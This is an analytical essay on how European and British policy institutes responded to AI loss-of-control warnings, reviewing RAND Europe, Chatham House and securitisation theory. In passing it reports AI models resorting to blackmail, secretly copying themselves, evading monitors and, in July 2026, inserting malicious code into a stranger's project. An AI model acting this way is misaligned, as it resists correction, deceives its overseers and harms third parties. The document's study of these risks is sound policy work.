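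Negele and colleagues also considered the risk of people losing control of AGI itself. They wrote that making AI reliably pursue what people want is an unsolved scientific problem, and cited laboratory experiments in which models had resorted to blackmail or secretly made backups of themselves. They distinguished active loss of control, in which a system seizes power, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually give it up. British officials had described much the same two routes before the Bletchley summit. Negele and colleagues added that no existing safety method could give enough assurance for more advanced models.

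Loss of control gets two paragraphs, about half a page, in a two-page passage that also covers terrorists' use of AGI and coups by small groups who control it. The chapter on whether Europe is prepared runs to about twenty pages, most of which compare European models, chips, money and staff with those of America and China. These proportions affect what a busy reader remembers, although a paper on geopolitics will naturally spend more space on states, and other scientists had already reviewed the evidence on loss of control in detail. The paper describes Europe's choice as one between "deep dependence on foreign AI systems" and marginalisation, both of which are ways of losing to other countries.

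### What Europe has and what its governments know

European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. The EU had nearly 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% for America and 14% for China. These computing figures are rough, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. EU start-ups received about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in early 2024. Most of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations in 2022, while continental Europe had 8% and Britain another 8%.

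The evidence on adoption is weaker. Eurostat found that 13.5% of EU firms used AI in 2024, ranging from 24% in Denmark to 4% in Romania. An American survey found about 8%, but it covered only AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In a McKinsey survey, 82% of respondents in North America and 80% in Europe said their organisations used AI somewhere. Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe was probably somewhat behind, and surveys this different can't support a much stronger conclusion.

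Their finding about awareness matters more for catastrophic risk. By strategic awareness they meant a government's ability to track what the best models can do, judge the effects on society and security, and know where its rivals stand. A government needs it whether it fears falling behind or losing control. The executive summary calls this awareness "uneven" across Europe, and the detail bears that out:

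- **Britain** had given its AI Security Institute £100 million to start with. With its parent ministry at the time, it had an estimated 300 or more people working on AI policy and awareness.
- **The EU's AI Office** had stronger legal powers over AI companies but a starting budget of only €46 million. It also hired slowly and had no mandate for defence or national security.
- **France** had linked several existing bodies into a national institute that could work on security. Critics doubted that its budget was stable and expected rivalry among its members.
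- **Germany** had AI specialists scattered across its ministries, no equivalent institute, and no seat in the international network of AI safety institutes.

Negele and colleagues argued that Britain's expertise had allowed it to lead on AI policy, and gave the Bletchley summit as an example. They got the order of events partly wrong, since Sunak announced the institute only six days before the summit. Burnham's warning to MPs is better evidence for their argument, because it came from the institute. Negele and colleagues thought continental governments lacked political will rather than people with the right skills, and so could catch up fairly easily.

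RAND Europe has since tried to help with this directly. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI emergency. The British institute helped develop the exercises, and Afek Shamir also worked on the AGI paper. Such exercises give officials practice with a danger they might otherwise only hear about in a briefing, but three sessions reach very few people.

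### A second Draghi report

Negele and colleagues' main recommendation was that the president of the European Commission order another report, an "AGI Preparedness Report". Their model was the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. The lead author would need the highest political standing and technical credibility. A small team, some of them paid several times the normal EU salary, would finish the report within about six months, and the lead author would present it to the heads of government.

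Negele and colleagues have sensible reasons for not proposing policies straight away. The EU could spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres that a change in technology then made useless. AGI would also affect defence, taxes, jobs and diplomacy together, and no single ministry covers them all. The difficulty is how long this approach would take. They report that the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations a year after his report. If the EU took six months to get its AGI plan and then implemented it at the same rate, it would have carried out about a ninth of the plan after 18 months.

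The new report would cover three questions: how Europe can profit from AGI and remain sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. Catastrophic risk comes up under the second and third. The team would work out how governments could decide quickly after a loss-of-control incident, what police, armies and health agencies would need in a crisis, and whether Europe could supply the technology for checking compliance with a treaty between America and China.

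Governments could usefully agree in advance who is in charge and which events justify emergency measures. Negele and colleagues suggested triggers including models that work alone on month-long tasks, widespread disruption to jobs, and a credible demonstration that a model could enable catastrophic misuse. They did not include direct signs that people are losing control, such as a model that evades its monitors, which British testers had recorded by December 2026.

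The report's recommendations would not reduce the danger by themselves, because they would give nobody the power to test a model or stop a company from training one. The paper only lists options on the largest question, which is what kind of international order Europe should want. Europe could leave AGI to the market, call for a global pause once AI passes agreed risk thresholds, support an American bid for supremacy, work towards a single international project, or back a global regulator. Some of these could make loss of control much more likely than others would. For example, an American bid for supremacy would probably intensify the race that, by the paper's own reasoning, tempts developers to neglect safety.

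Negele and colleagues accepted that AGI is a serious policy problem in its own right and that people might lose control of it. But most of their report recasts the problem as one of European weakness. They even place the question of whether Europe should build its own frontier models under sovereignty, with a few words on how it could do so safely.

### The case against fear of falling behind

*Europe 2031* takes the worry about Europe's position much further. Two of its contributors, Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker, had also worked on the AGI paper. The story follows two fictional characters: Caroline Dubois, who works on trade at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German entrepreneur in California. It opens in March 2031 with Caroline in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking, while six people down the corridor decide Europe's fate.

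The early chapters are good on why a warning fails to spread inside an institution. When Caroline tells her unit that AI companies are using their own models to build the next ones, a colleague asks for peer-reviewed studies and the meeting moves on. Her colleagues are effectively not allowed to use ChatGPT or Claude on their work computers, so they cannot easily find out for themselves. Juijn and colleagues wrote that by the time of the Paris summit, Europe was "focused on competitiveness, not safety". They fault the summit for the Commission's €200 billion announcement, which they describe as largely old money under a new name, rather than for this focus on competitiveness.

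Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how foreign-policy analysts deal with inconclusive evidence, objected to the scenario's approach in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*. She shared the frustration with Brussels, but thought the scenario presented one risk, dependence on foreign AI, and one main remedy, more data centres in Europe, as if the choice were obvious. She was more concerned that the scenario accepted the AI race than about who would own the technology, which had been Caffarra's objection.

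She pointed out that the remedy depends on several assumptions. One is that European data centres would protect Europe from American pressure even though the leading AI companies remained American. Another is that building them would not speed up AI development, or that the extra speed would be harmless. The most important is that governments cannot slow the race together. If they can, Europe could spend its money and political effort on improving its position in a race it should have been trying to stop.

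A commenter defended the scenario as a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report. The commenter said it was about how Europe could keep the ability to act, not what Europe should do with that ability, and that without it Europe could do little about international coordination anyway. Weiler replied that how Europe gains this ability affects what it can do with it. If Europe builds huge data centres with American companies, it may speed up AI development, make those companies more powerful, and weaken the regulations it would otherwise use to restrain them.

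The commenter has a point, because a continent with no chips, models or money has little to bargain with. Weiler's reply is stronger on catastrophe, since the ability to act does not help if building it has already made the danger worse. Data centres could give Europe bargaining power and help limit the danger if governments attached conditions to them. A data centre in France is subject to French law, so France could require inspections in return for a permit. But a government terrified of falling behind will be tempted to drop such conditions first.

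The AGI paper answers the scenario well by stating that whether to race "remains a policy choice and not a law of nature" and raising the question of what Europe could offer besides another competitor. The Centre for Future Generations has suggested that Europe could develop ways of tracking chips and keeping tamper-evident records of their use, then offer these methods as a broker outside the rivalry between America and China. Europe could do this without having the best AI models, but the two countries would first have to agree on something to verify.

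## Chatham House's 2026 plan for an AI crisis

On 30 March 2026 Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 38-page paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026). The paper argued that binding international rules for AI were close to impossible for now, but that America and China might agree on some after a crisis. It recommended that governments prepare the texts, powers and contacts they would need when one came.

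All four authors worked in the institute's Digital Society Programme, which Krasodomski directs. The paper is therefore much better evidence of the institute's priorities than the nine essays Chatham House published in 2024, nearly all of which were by guests. The authors interviewed crisis experts in 2025, and the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported the project.

### Extinction and airline tickets

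Six months earlier, extinction had come up at Chatham House only as an opening topic. Krasodomski, chairing a public discussion of the state of AI on 2 October 2025, began with a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Krasodomski then mentioned the psychologist Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence, and asked which of them was right (Chatham House, 2025).

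His guests mostly discussed how reliable AI systems are instead of answering his question. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, said that risk depends on where people use a system. On a standard test built around shops and airlines, the best models succeeded about 70% of the time, and she doubted that anyone would accept a 30% chance of flying to the wrong city. Simon Biggs of Anthropic replied that a person or a simple piece of code can often catch the last 5% of errors. He expected the number of fully automated tasks to rise "until there is nothing left", which Goldfarb-Tarrant disputed. Before taking questions, Krasodomski told his guests he would skip the one about Yudkowsky.

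He ended by asking the audience where a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable, and gave war as an example. Error rates are a sensible way to think about airline tickets, where mistakes are common and someone can correct them, but a poor guide to a failure that only has to happen once. Goldfarb-Tarrant came closer to addressing catastrophic misuse when she pointed out that criminals tolerate more errors than airlines do, so AI may become useful for attacks before it is reliable enough for ordinary business.

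### A forecast from New Delhi

The idea of preparing for a crisis appeared in February 2026 in Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a short comment on the New Delhi summit. It correctly predicted that the meeting would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. According to Brookings (2026), the United States endorsed the declaration but still opposed formal structures for governing AI globally.

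The author preferred smaller gatherings, where scientists and officials could agree on technical standards or "red lines" for unacceptable risks such as bioterrorism. Countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could then take the results to larger meetings. The institute's comment before Bletchley had relied on a summit to create momentum.

The February comment also stated directly that the risk was growing as AI advanced, while the 2023 comment had attributed nearly every opinion about the danger to somebody else. It ended with a warning that a global AI crisis might arrive before effective international rules did. The crisis could be minor, like malware that someone manages to stop, or major, like a bioweapon. Both examples are misuse, and the comment does not mention loss of control.

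### Why Wilkinson and colleagues expected deadlock

The March paper developed that warning into a full argument, starting with the interests of the countries that would have to sign a treaty. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its models' weights and training methods to outsiders. Middle powers such as Britain want investment and access to the technology more than they want strict rules.

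International bodies cannot overrule these governments. The UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what the least willing country will accept, and it lacks the technical staff to keep up with AI. Companies control the most advanced models and most of the information about them, and they have far more money. Wilkinson and colleagues cited an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, while the EU had set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Trust in scientists and regulators has also declined, so governments cannot easily agree on how dangerous AI is or whether a rival is keeping its promises.

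They argued that a crisis could change this because doing nothing would suddenly cost more than cooperating. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block them. But the opportunity would not last, and the result would depend on four things:

- whether people saw the event as a shared international threat or as one company's accident;
- whether somebody with accepted authority could act quickly;
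- whether suitable laws and organisations already existed;
- whether enough of the important players gained from keeping the new rules afterwards.

In the misuse scenarios, a small group might engineer a pathogen that overwhelms the world's health systems, or plotters might topple a government with propaganda, faked videos of its leaders and cyberattacks. In the malfunction scenarios, an autonomous weapon might pick the wrong target and start a war, or AI running a power grid might fail and paralyse a country. In the third group, which concerns society's dependence on AI, banks, hospitals and food distribution could fail if the main AI providers all failed at once.

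The paper's summary lists loss of control as one of three ways a crisis might begin, along with a financial failure and the misuse of autonomous weapons. The detailed scenarios include only one sentence on it, about highly capable systems that undermine human oversight and make damaging decisions quickly. The box containing these scenarios has "most likely" in its title but doesn't rank them or give their likelihoods. This omission matters because preparing for a bank failure is very different from preparing for an AI system that resists being switched off.

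Wilkinson and colleagues describe AGI or superintelligence as a prize for whoever wins the race and "an existential risk should the race be lost", where "existential" refers to national defeat. They later mention risks to humanity's existence as the concern of one of several groups that want AI governance, but decline to "arbitrate among them".

### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

The plan's best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. The collapse of the American market in risky mortgages spread through the world's credit system and wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Afterwards the G20 became the main forum for economic policy, governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers, and the Basel III agreement set tougher capital requirements for banks.

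Wilkinson and colleagues thought this worked because all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and institutions with emergency powers already existed. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules. For AI, they concluded that the institutions should be built before a crisis and include more countries.

But Basel III was the third version of standards that central bankers had been writing together since the 1980s. The crisis led them to toughen existing international rules, and AI has no such rules. The case therefore supports the advice to prepare much more than the idea that a crisis can break a deadlock.

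The second case is WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays). In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, and the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

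Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, partly through informal contacts with private companies. The government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that a narrow technical crisis is easier to manage than a broad one because people defer to the experts. They also concluded that countries need prepared channels abroad as well as a good team at home.

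WannaCry changed little internationally. The paper's summary says the attack helped clarify what states may not do in cyberspace, but a footnote says UN experts had developed those norms as early as 2015, two years before the attack.

Wilkinson and colleagues took COVID-19 as a warning that even a huge crisis can fail to produce good rules if its cause is disputed, politics has damaged trust in the experts, and governments can blame one another. Officially, the pandemic killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments still followed their own policies, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus had come from, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. The agreement its members later adopted leaves important points optional, including fair access to vaccines.

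By these criteria, an AI crisis would probably turn out much as COVID-19 did. The paper attributes the deadlock to rival powers, distrusted experts and secretive companies, and a disaster would not remove these obstacles. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shut down American hospitals. Officials in Washington might blame a Chinese model, Beijing would deny it, and the company that held the records would seek legal advice before sharing them. A loss of control might be somewhat easier to handle, since no government would have intended it, but people would still ask whose model it was.

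### What governments should have ready

The first recommendation is to draft treaties now for governments to sign when they are ready. Diplomats would settle the scope, the main obligations and how to check compliance. They would also write separate modules so that governments could choose those that suited the crisis, such as a biological attack or a financial collapse. The example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft on phasing out a group of refrigerant gases existed for years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016.

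Kigali is an odd example for the paper's argument because the account of it involves no crisis. Diplomats had a text ready when the politics changed, and the same method could also work to prevent a disaster.

Governments would also agree on red lines in advance, and crossing one would trigger a fixed response, such as threat reporting if there were evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon. Existing bodies could prepare without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

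AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and advise, would get more money, formal duties in an emergency and staff close to the politicians in charge. National laws would list the events that give officials special powers to demand data from companies quickly, temporarily restrict how a system operates and call on allies for help. Courts and public scrutiny would prevent abuse of these powers. Teams of experts from several countries' institutes would diagnose the problem, and the first teams would come from allies that already share intelligence.

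This is probably the part of the plan most useful for addressing catastrophic risk, because Britain's institute still depends on companies' goodwill to see their models. But Wilkinson and colleagues did not suggest what the triggers should be, whereas RAND Europe's AGI paper had done so three months earlier.

Wilkinson and colleagues also wanted developers to build two kinds of safety device. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, such as the last piece of information someone needs to carry out a chemical attack. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the whole system. A company can use a kill switch on its own servers, but nobody can use one on every copy of an open model. The switch is also least dependable against a system that is good at evading human control, which is when people would need it most. Wilkinson and colleagues valued these devices partly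 as a way to build trust between companies and governments. They left installation to the companies, although they had argued earlier that companies resist costly safety rules.

A real shutdown followed within three months, when Washington froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, but in September AI companies still faced no mandatory national framework, only a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The freeze supports the claim that officials in a hurry use whatever powers they already have. It also shows the harm caused by poor preparation, since the order cut off America's allies along with everyone else.

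Under the plan, rivals would communicate through a channel modelled on the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists would keep their own channels open, as American and Chinese researchers already do in a series of meetings that began in 2023. Companies would set up emergency lines to governments and share more of what they know about failures, anonymously if necessary. Allies would investigate incidents jointly and practise responding to them in simulations.

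A hotline would be cheap and could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war. The treaty drafts are harder to produce, because they require some of the agreement that the paper describes as nearly impossible. Wilkinson and colleagues answered that governments can discuss a hypothetical emergency more freely, since nobody has to spend money or accept limits yet. That may be true of many clauses, but it will not help much with inspections, because China would object just as much to a draft that required it to show outsiders its models.

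### Crises that leave nobody to legislate

After every crisis in the paper, people were still able to write better rules. Nobody could do so after extinction, and people might not be able to after a lesser disaster if the AI system remained out of control. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* quotes a 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Diplomats had years to discuss WannaCry after a researcher stopped it, but they would have to negotiate about an uncontrolled AI system while it was still acting.

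Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that smaller failures are likely to come first. This fits quite well with what happened in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. The AI Security Institute, quoted by Fortune (2026), said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". Governments could have used the incident to prepare for a worse one, but no binding international rules had followed by December. For the plan to work, a crisis has to be bad enough to make governments act but mild enough for them to recover from, and such a crisis may never happen.

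Loss of control also does not have to look like a crisis. A month before the paper came out, *Q&A* (2026), from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology (IST), compared it to going bankrupt in a Hemingway novel, "Gradually, and then suddenly". If people hand over one decision after another, there may be no single day on which ministers feel they must act. Climate change is a better guide to this kind of danger than WannaCry, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves cited climate change as a crisis that has produced inadequate commitments.

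Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates technological change, institutions will have no time for slow trial and error. That would make it more important to prepare in advance, but it would also make governments less likely to learn from a first disaster in time to prevent a second.

The choice of cases is also a weakness. Wilkinson and colleagues selected three crises that differed in scale and in how people responded, and they acknowledged that the study was not comprehensive. Only one of the three led to strong international rules. Three cases chosen this way can't show how often crises produce good rules, and they leave out agreements reached without a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there.

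The Option Space, a Substack blog, looked at a wider range of disasters, including nuclear and environmental ones. It found that successful cooperation seems to depend on five conditions being in place before the crisis, and that without them even severe incidents may lead to poor responses. This supports the advice to prepare, but these cases were also chosen partly because people often mention them in discussions of AI, so they are not a basis for estimating the odds either.

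Waiting for a crisis could weaken prevention, because a minister who hears that progress depends on a disaster has a good excuse to do nothing difficult until one happens. Wilkinson and colleagues anticipated this concern. They wrote more than once that they did not think crises were desirable, and they called their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in time. Some of the preparations they proposed, especially stronger institutes and better monitoring, would also help prevent a crisis.

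Their answer is fair, but they went too far in writing that comprehensive efforts to agree on rules beforehand appeared "structurally impossible". Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) had described many of the same obstacles in *International Affairs*, Chatham House's own journal, but proposed strengthening the weak collection of international bodies that already work on AI, in the hope that small improvements would reinforce one another. This would also be slow, but it would not require a crisis to hurt people first. A government could do this while preparing for a crisis.

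One web search and one news search for the paper's title in late 2026 found no published reply. Officials may well have discussed the paper in private, but there seems to have been little public debate about its proposal that governments prepare emergency powers over an entire industry.

### Chatham House after the crisis paper

The March paper accepts that AI could help cause mass death and that people might lose control of it, and its remedies include ways to stop a dangerous system. But it judges a crisis mainly by the international rules that follow. It considers COVID-19 a failure largely because the pandemic produced no lasting system for handling the next one. In April, the institute's panel *AI and National Security* (2026) asked who was "really in control" of AI, referring to governments and companies.

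The warning became much harder to ignore in September. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

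Chatham House took up the subject the same month. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears*, an episode of the institute's podcast, its director, Maddox (2026), discussed whether it was time to slow down. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wrote that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Two years earlier he had attributed doubts about humanity's survival to "AI prophets".

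His change of tone is better evidence than a comparison of the institute's 2023 and 2026 texts, because most of those have different authors. The March paper does not show that Afina, Lewis or the team that commented on Bletchley changed their minds, because none of them wrote it.

Guest contributors wanted faster action than Wilkinson and colleagues did. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, said in a Chatham House magazine interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), that the sooner governments regulated AI, the better. Yvette Cooper, as foreign secretary, wrote an essay for the institute urging action before the world saw an AI "equivalent" of Hiroshima, according to a hostile blog post about the essay, Eaarthnet's *The Real Hiroshima Risk*.

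The institute still focuses on diplomacy and often on Britain's role, but its remedies are more forceful than in 2023, when it published a comment hoping for a panel of experts and a host for the next summit. In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommended that Britain help other middle powers to cooperate. In December Krasodomski wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control. He was calling for prevention nine months after co-writing a paper that offered little hope of it, and his proposal still required Washington and Beijing to agree.

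## Why security establishments found the warning hard to absorb

By December 2026, three and a half years after the extinction statement, Krasodomski was calling for guardrails against loss of control. Searches had still found nothing on the subject from ECFR, and RUSI had left the argument mostly to guests. None of the institutes seems to have explained its response, so the reasons have to be inferred from their texts and from people close to the debate. Several reasons are plausible, and each should have left a different pattern, for example in which dangers an institute took up or when it changed its position.

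### How a danger becomes a security matter

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of why people treat some dangers as matters of security and not others. In securitisation, as they called the process, a speaker with accepted authority presents something as an existential threat to something people value, insists that it is urgent, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience agrees, the issue becomes a security matter. "Existential" has a broader meaning here than in the AI debate, since the thing under threat may be a state or a way of life rather than the human species.

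Securitization theory does not depend on whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive. An audience can accept a false warning or ignore a true one. Wæver also warned that governments may invoke security to take more power than they need.

Buzan and Wæver later wrote about "macrosecuritisation", in which the thing under threat can be as large as humanity. They thought that states and civilisations hold people's concern for longer than humanity does, perhaps because humanity has no rivals to define itself against. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wanted a security policy centred on humanity's survival. In later work, he blamed great-power rivalry for most failures to unite against a shared danger. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*,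 credits him with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly left the word undefined. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that rival great powers heavily influenced national-security thinking, which made deterrence look reasonable and obscured the alternative.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also separate the language of threat, which identifies an enemy and justifies exceptional action, from the language of risk, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions. They coded 25 American texts and found both. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times, and 10.7% of its coded passages concerned militarisation. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 1.6% of coded passages concerned militarisation and 20.3%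 concerned regulation.

They class the extinction statement as the language of threat because it presents AI as a danger to all humanity and puts it beside nuclear war. This is debatable, since the statement also mentions pandemics, uses the word "risk" and names no enemy. The statement was as urgent as a military warning, but it gave security analysts no adversary to monitor and no action to take.

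### Whom Bletchley persuaded

At Bletchley, the speakers were AI scientists, company leaders and Sunak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May 2023, discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced the summit the next month and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

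The governments to which the warning was addressed accepted part of it. Their declaration mentioned catastrophic harm but not extinction, and they took no exceptional measures. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the safety institutes that followed were technical bodies.

In the theory's terms, the speakers had warned of a threat and the governments agreed to manage a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this is usually the better outcome, because routine regulation lasts longer than an emergency and makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. The declaration and the roundtable notes show what the governments accepted, but they are less useful for understanding the institutes, because none of the five was on the guest list and the speakers had barely tried to persuade them.

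Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he divided the participants into three camps. The "doomers", a mocking name he had picked up from technology circles, feared that people were deliberately building something cleverer than themselves. The optimists, several of them from Meta, thought the dangers were fairly mild. Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a series of useful technologies with separate problems, each manageable with enough thought. In this view, disinformation, lost jobs and the control of military AI need different remedies, so there is "no single such thing as AI safety".

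Securo-pragmatism comes close to a method for restating the warning as a set of familiar problems. Each of these can be sent to an existing department, but no department handles loss of control. Martin's list of future dangers includes larger cyberattacks and easier access to bioweapons, but not a general-purpose system that escapes human control, which he left to the doomers.

His division into camps is one participant's impression, and it conflates how likely a disaster is with how practical a person is about preventing it. Bengio had worried about loss of control and had still proposed practical remedies at Chatham House. But the securo-pragmatist label fits most of the institutes' staff well, even though they were not at the summit. SWP's paper on software, for instance, proposes secure design and liability for the makers, the remedies Martin wanted.

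### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Afina and Lewis had looked for hard evidence that AI posed an existential risk and found none. British science officials, who consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, asked instead whether anyone could exclude the risk. They wrote in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. The ministers in Teo's roundtable used almost the same words a few days later, so they were probably repeating the officials' finding.

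Evidence can fail to prove a danger without ruling it out. A government that demands proof will then wait, while one that acts on any danger it can't exclude will take precautions. Neither standard is enough alone. Nobody can rule out an invasion from space, so a government needs some further reason to act, such as a plausible mechanism. The officials did say that for a disaster to happen, an AI system would have to outpace people's safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. Many of their experts thought this highly unlikely.

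*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes shifting the burden of proof to developers, who would have to make the case that a high-risk system is safe enough. Other industries already work this way. The approach suits a danger that outsiders cannot measure, although developers may not be able to measure it either.

Research on how people judge risk helps explain why the two sides found it so hard to agree. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), David Mandel points out that there are no comparable past cases for machines more intelligent than people, so both sides rely on loose analogies. Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, is an early exception to the security world's lack of interest.

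He drew on a 2023 study of forecasts for human extinction by 2100:

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters (median) | Experts on that cause (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3.0% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times theirs, and the study found more disagreement about AI than about nuclear, biological or climate risks. Yet each group rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, so an institute that studies nuclear war could not dismiss AI just because the probabilities were small. But it could reply that it studies nuclear war mainly because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species.

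If the institutes held back because they wanted proof, they would have asked openly for evidence, doubted loss of control more than misuse, and changed their minds as the evidence grew. Afina, Lewis and Csernatoni asked for evidence in print, and Feldstein complained that it was scarce, so the explanation is documented in their cases. Chatham House also changed its tone in 2026, after the hacking tests and the July incident, though Coxon's resignation and a new prime minister may have mattered as much. The explanation does not fit ECFR, which never asked for proof.

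### A danger with no enemy

Analysts usually assess a threat by asking what an opponent can do and what the opponent wants. This method works for terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, since they supply the intent and the AI adds to their ability. It does not fit a system that humans lose control of, because no person or government intended the harm. If this mismatch made the warning hard to absorb, institutes should have accepted warnings about misuse much more readily than warnings about loss of control.

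Most of the texts follow this pattern. Chatham House's 2026 work on an AI crisis dealt far more with misuse than with loss of control, and Rickli and Knappe classified even rogue agents under proliferation and malicious use.

The participants at Bletchley had also looked for a common enemy. According to CSIS, the discussion of cyber security seemed limited to terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, even though China was a major concern for specialists in Washington. With a Chinese delegation present, discussing government hacking would probably have started an argument. Biological weapons were easier to agree on because every country there had already signed the treaty banning them.

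Cooper's July 2026 essay was a clear attempt at securitisation. According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, she said that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and expected it to dominate foreign policy within two years. But when she spoke to the *Guardian* about the danger, she described states, criminals, extremists and terrorists who might use AI against Britain, as InternetUA's *Загроза десятиліття* (2026) reports.

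This explanation works better for defence institutes than for Chatham House, which publishes a great deal on climate change and health. Much of the danger in those fields has no enemy behind it, so Chatham House's researchers know how to study such problems. Even in defence, Browne got around the lack of an enemy by treating superintelligence itself as the opponent. A defence audience can follow that argument, but it also sounds like science fiction, which may have put some readers off.

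*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) suggests another reason analysts might have missed the danger. It contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. An analyst who imagines only the sudden kind will look for a hostile machine, find none, and overlook people gradually handing decisions to AI. Späth described this handover on the battlefield but did not connect it with the warning.

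The institutes may have passed over loss of control because it involved no enemy. None of them gave this reason, so it is an inference from what their authors chose to discuss, but the pattern is consistent enough to make it one of the better explanations.

### Who knew how the models worked

O'Sullivan's remark that Chatham House was not a technological research centre is probably the closest any of the five came to admitting a lack of expertise. Hiring engineers would have solved only part of the problem. The British officials noted that people without access to models under development would still struggle to monitor them, and that independent experts generally could not study their inner workings. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, companies still held most of this information in 2026.

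If this explanation is right, institutes with technical colleagues should have said the most about the warning, and the others should have turned to guests. RAND Europe, which had technical contributors, and RUSI, which brought in guests, both fit this pattern. But O'Shaughnessy and Patricia Lewis both had technical training and remained sceptical of the warning, so expertise seems to have affected how much an author could say rather than which side the author took.

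Some people in government think the main difficulty was never a lack of information. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, draws on interviews with senior national-security leaders, one of whom said, "We don’t have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told the interviewers that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers. A busy official who hears both may reasonably ignore the subject until somebody settles the argument.

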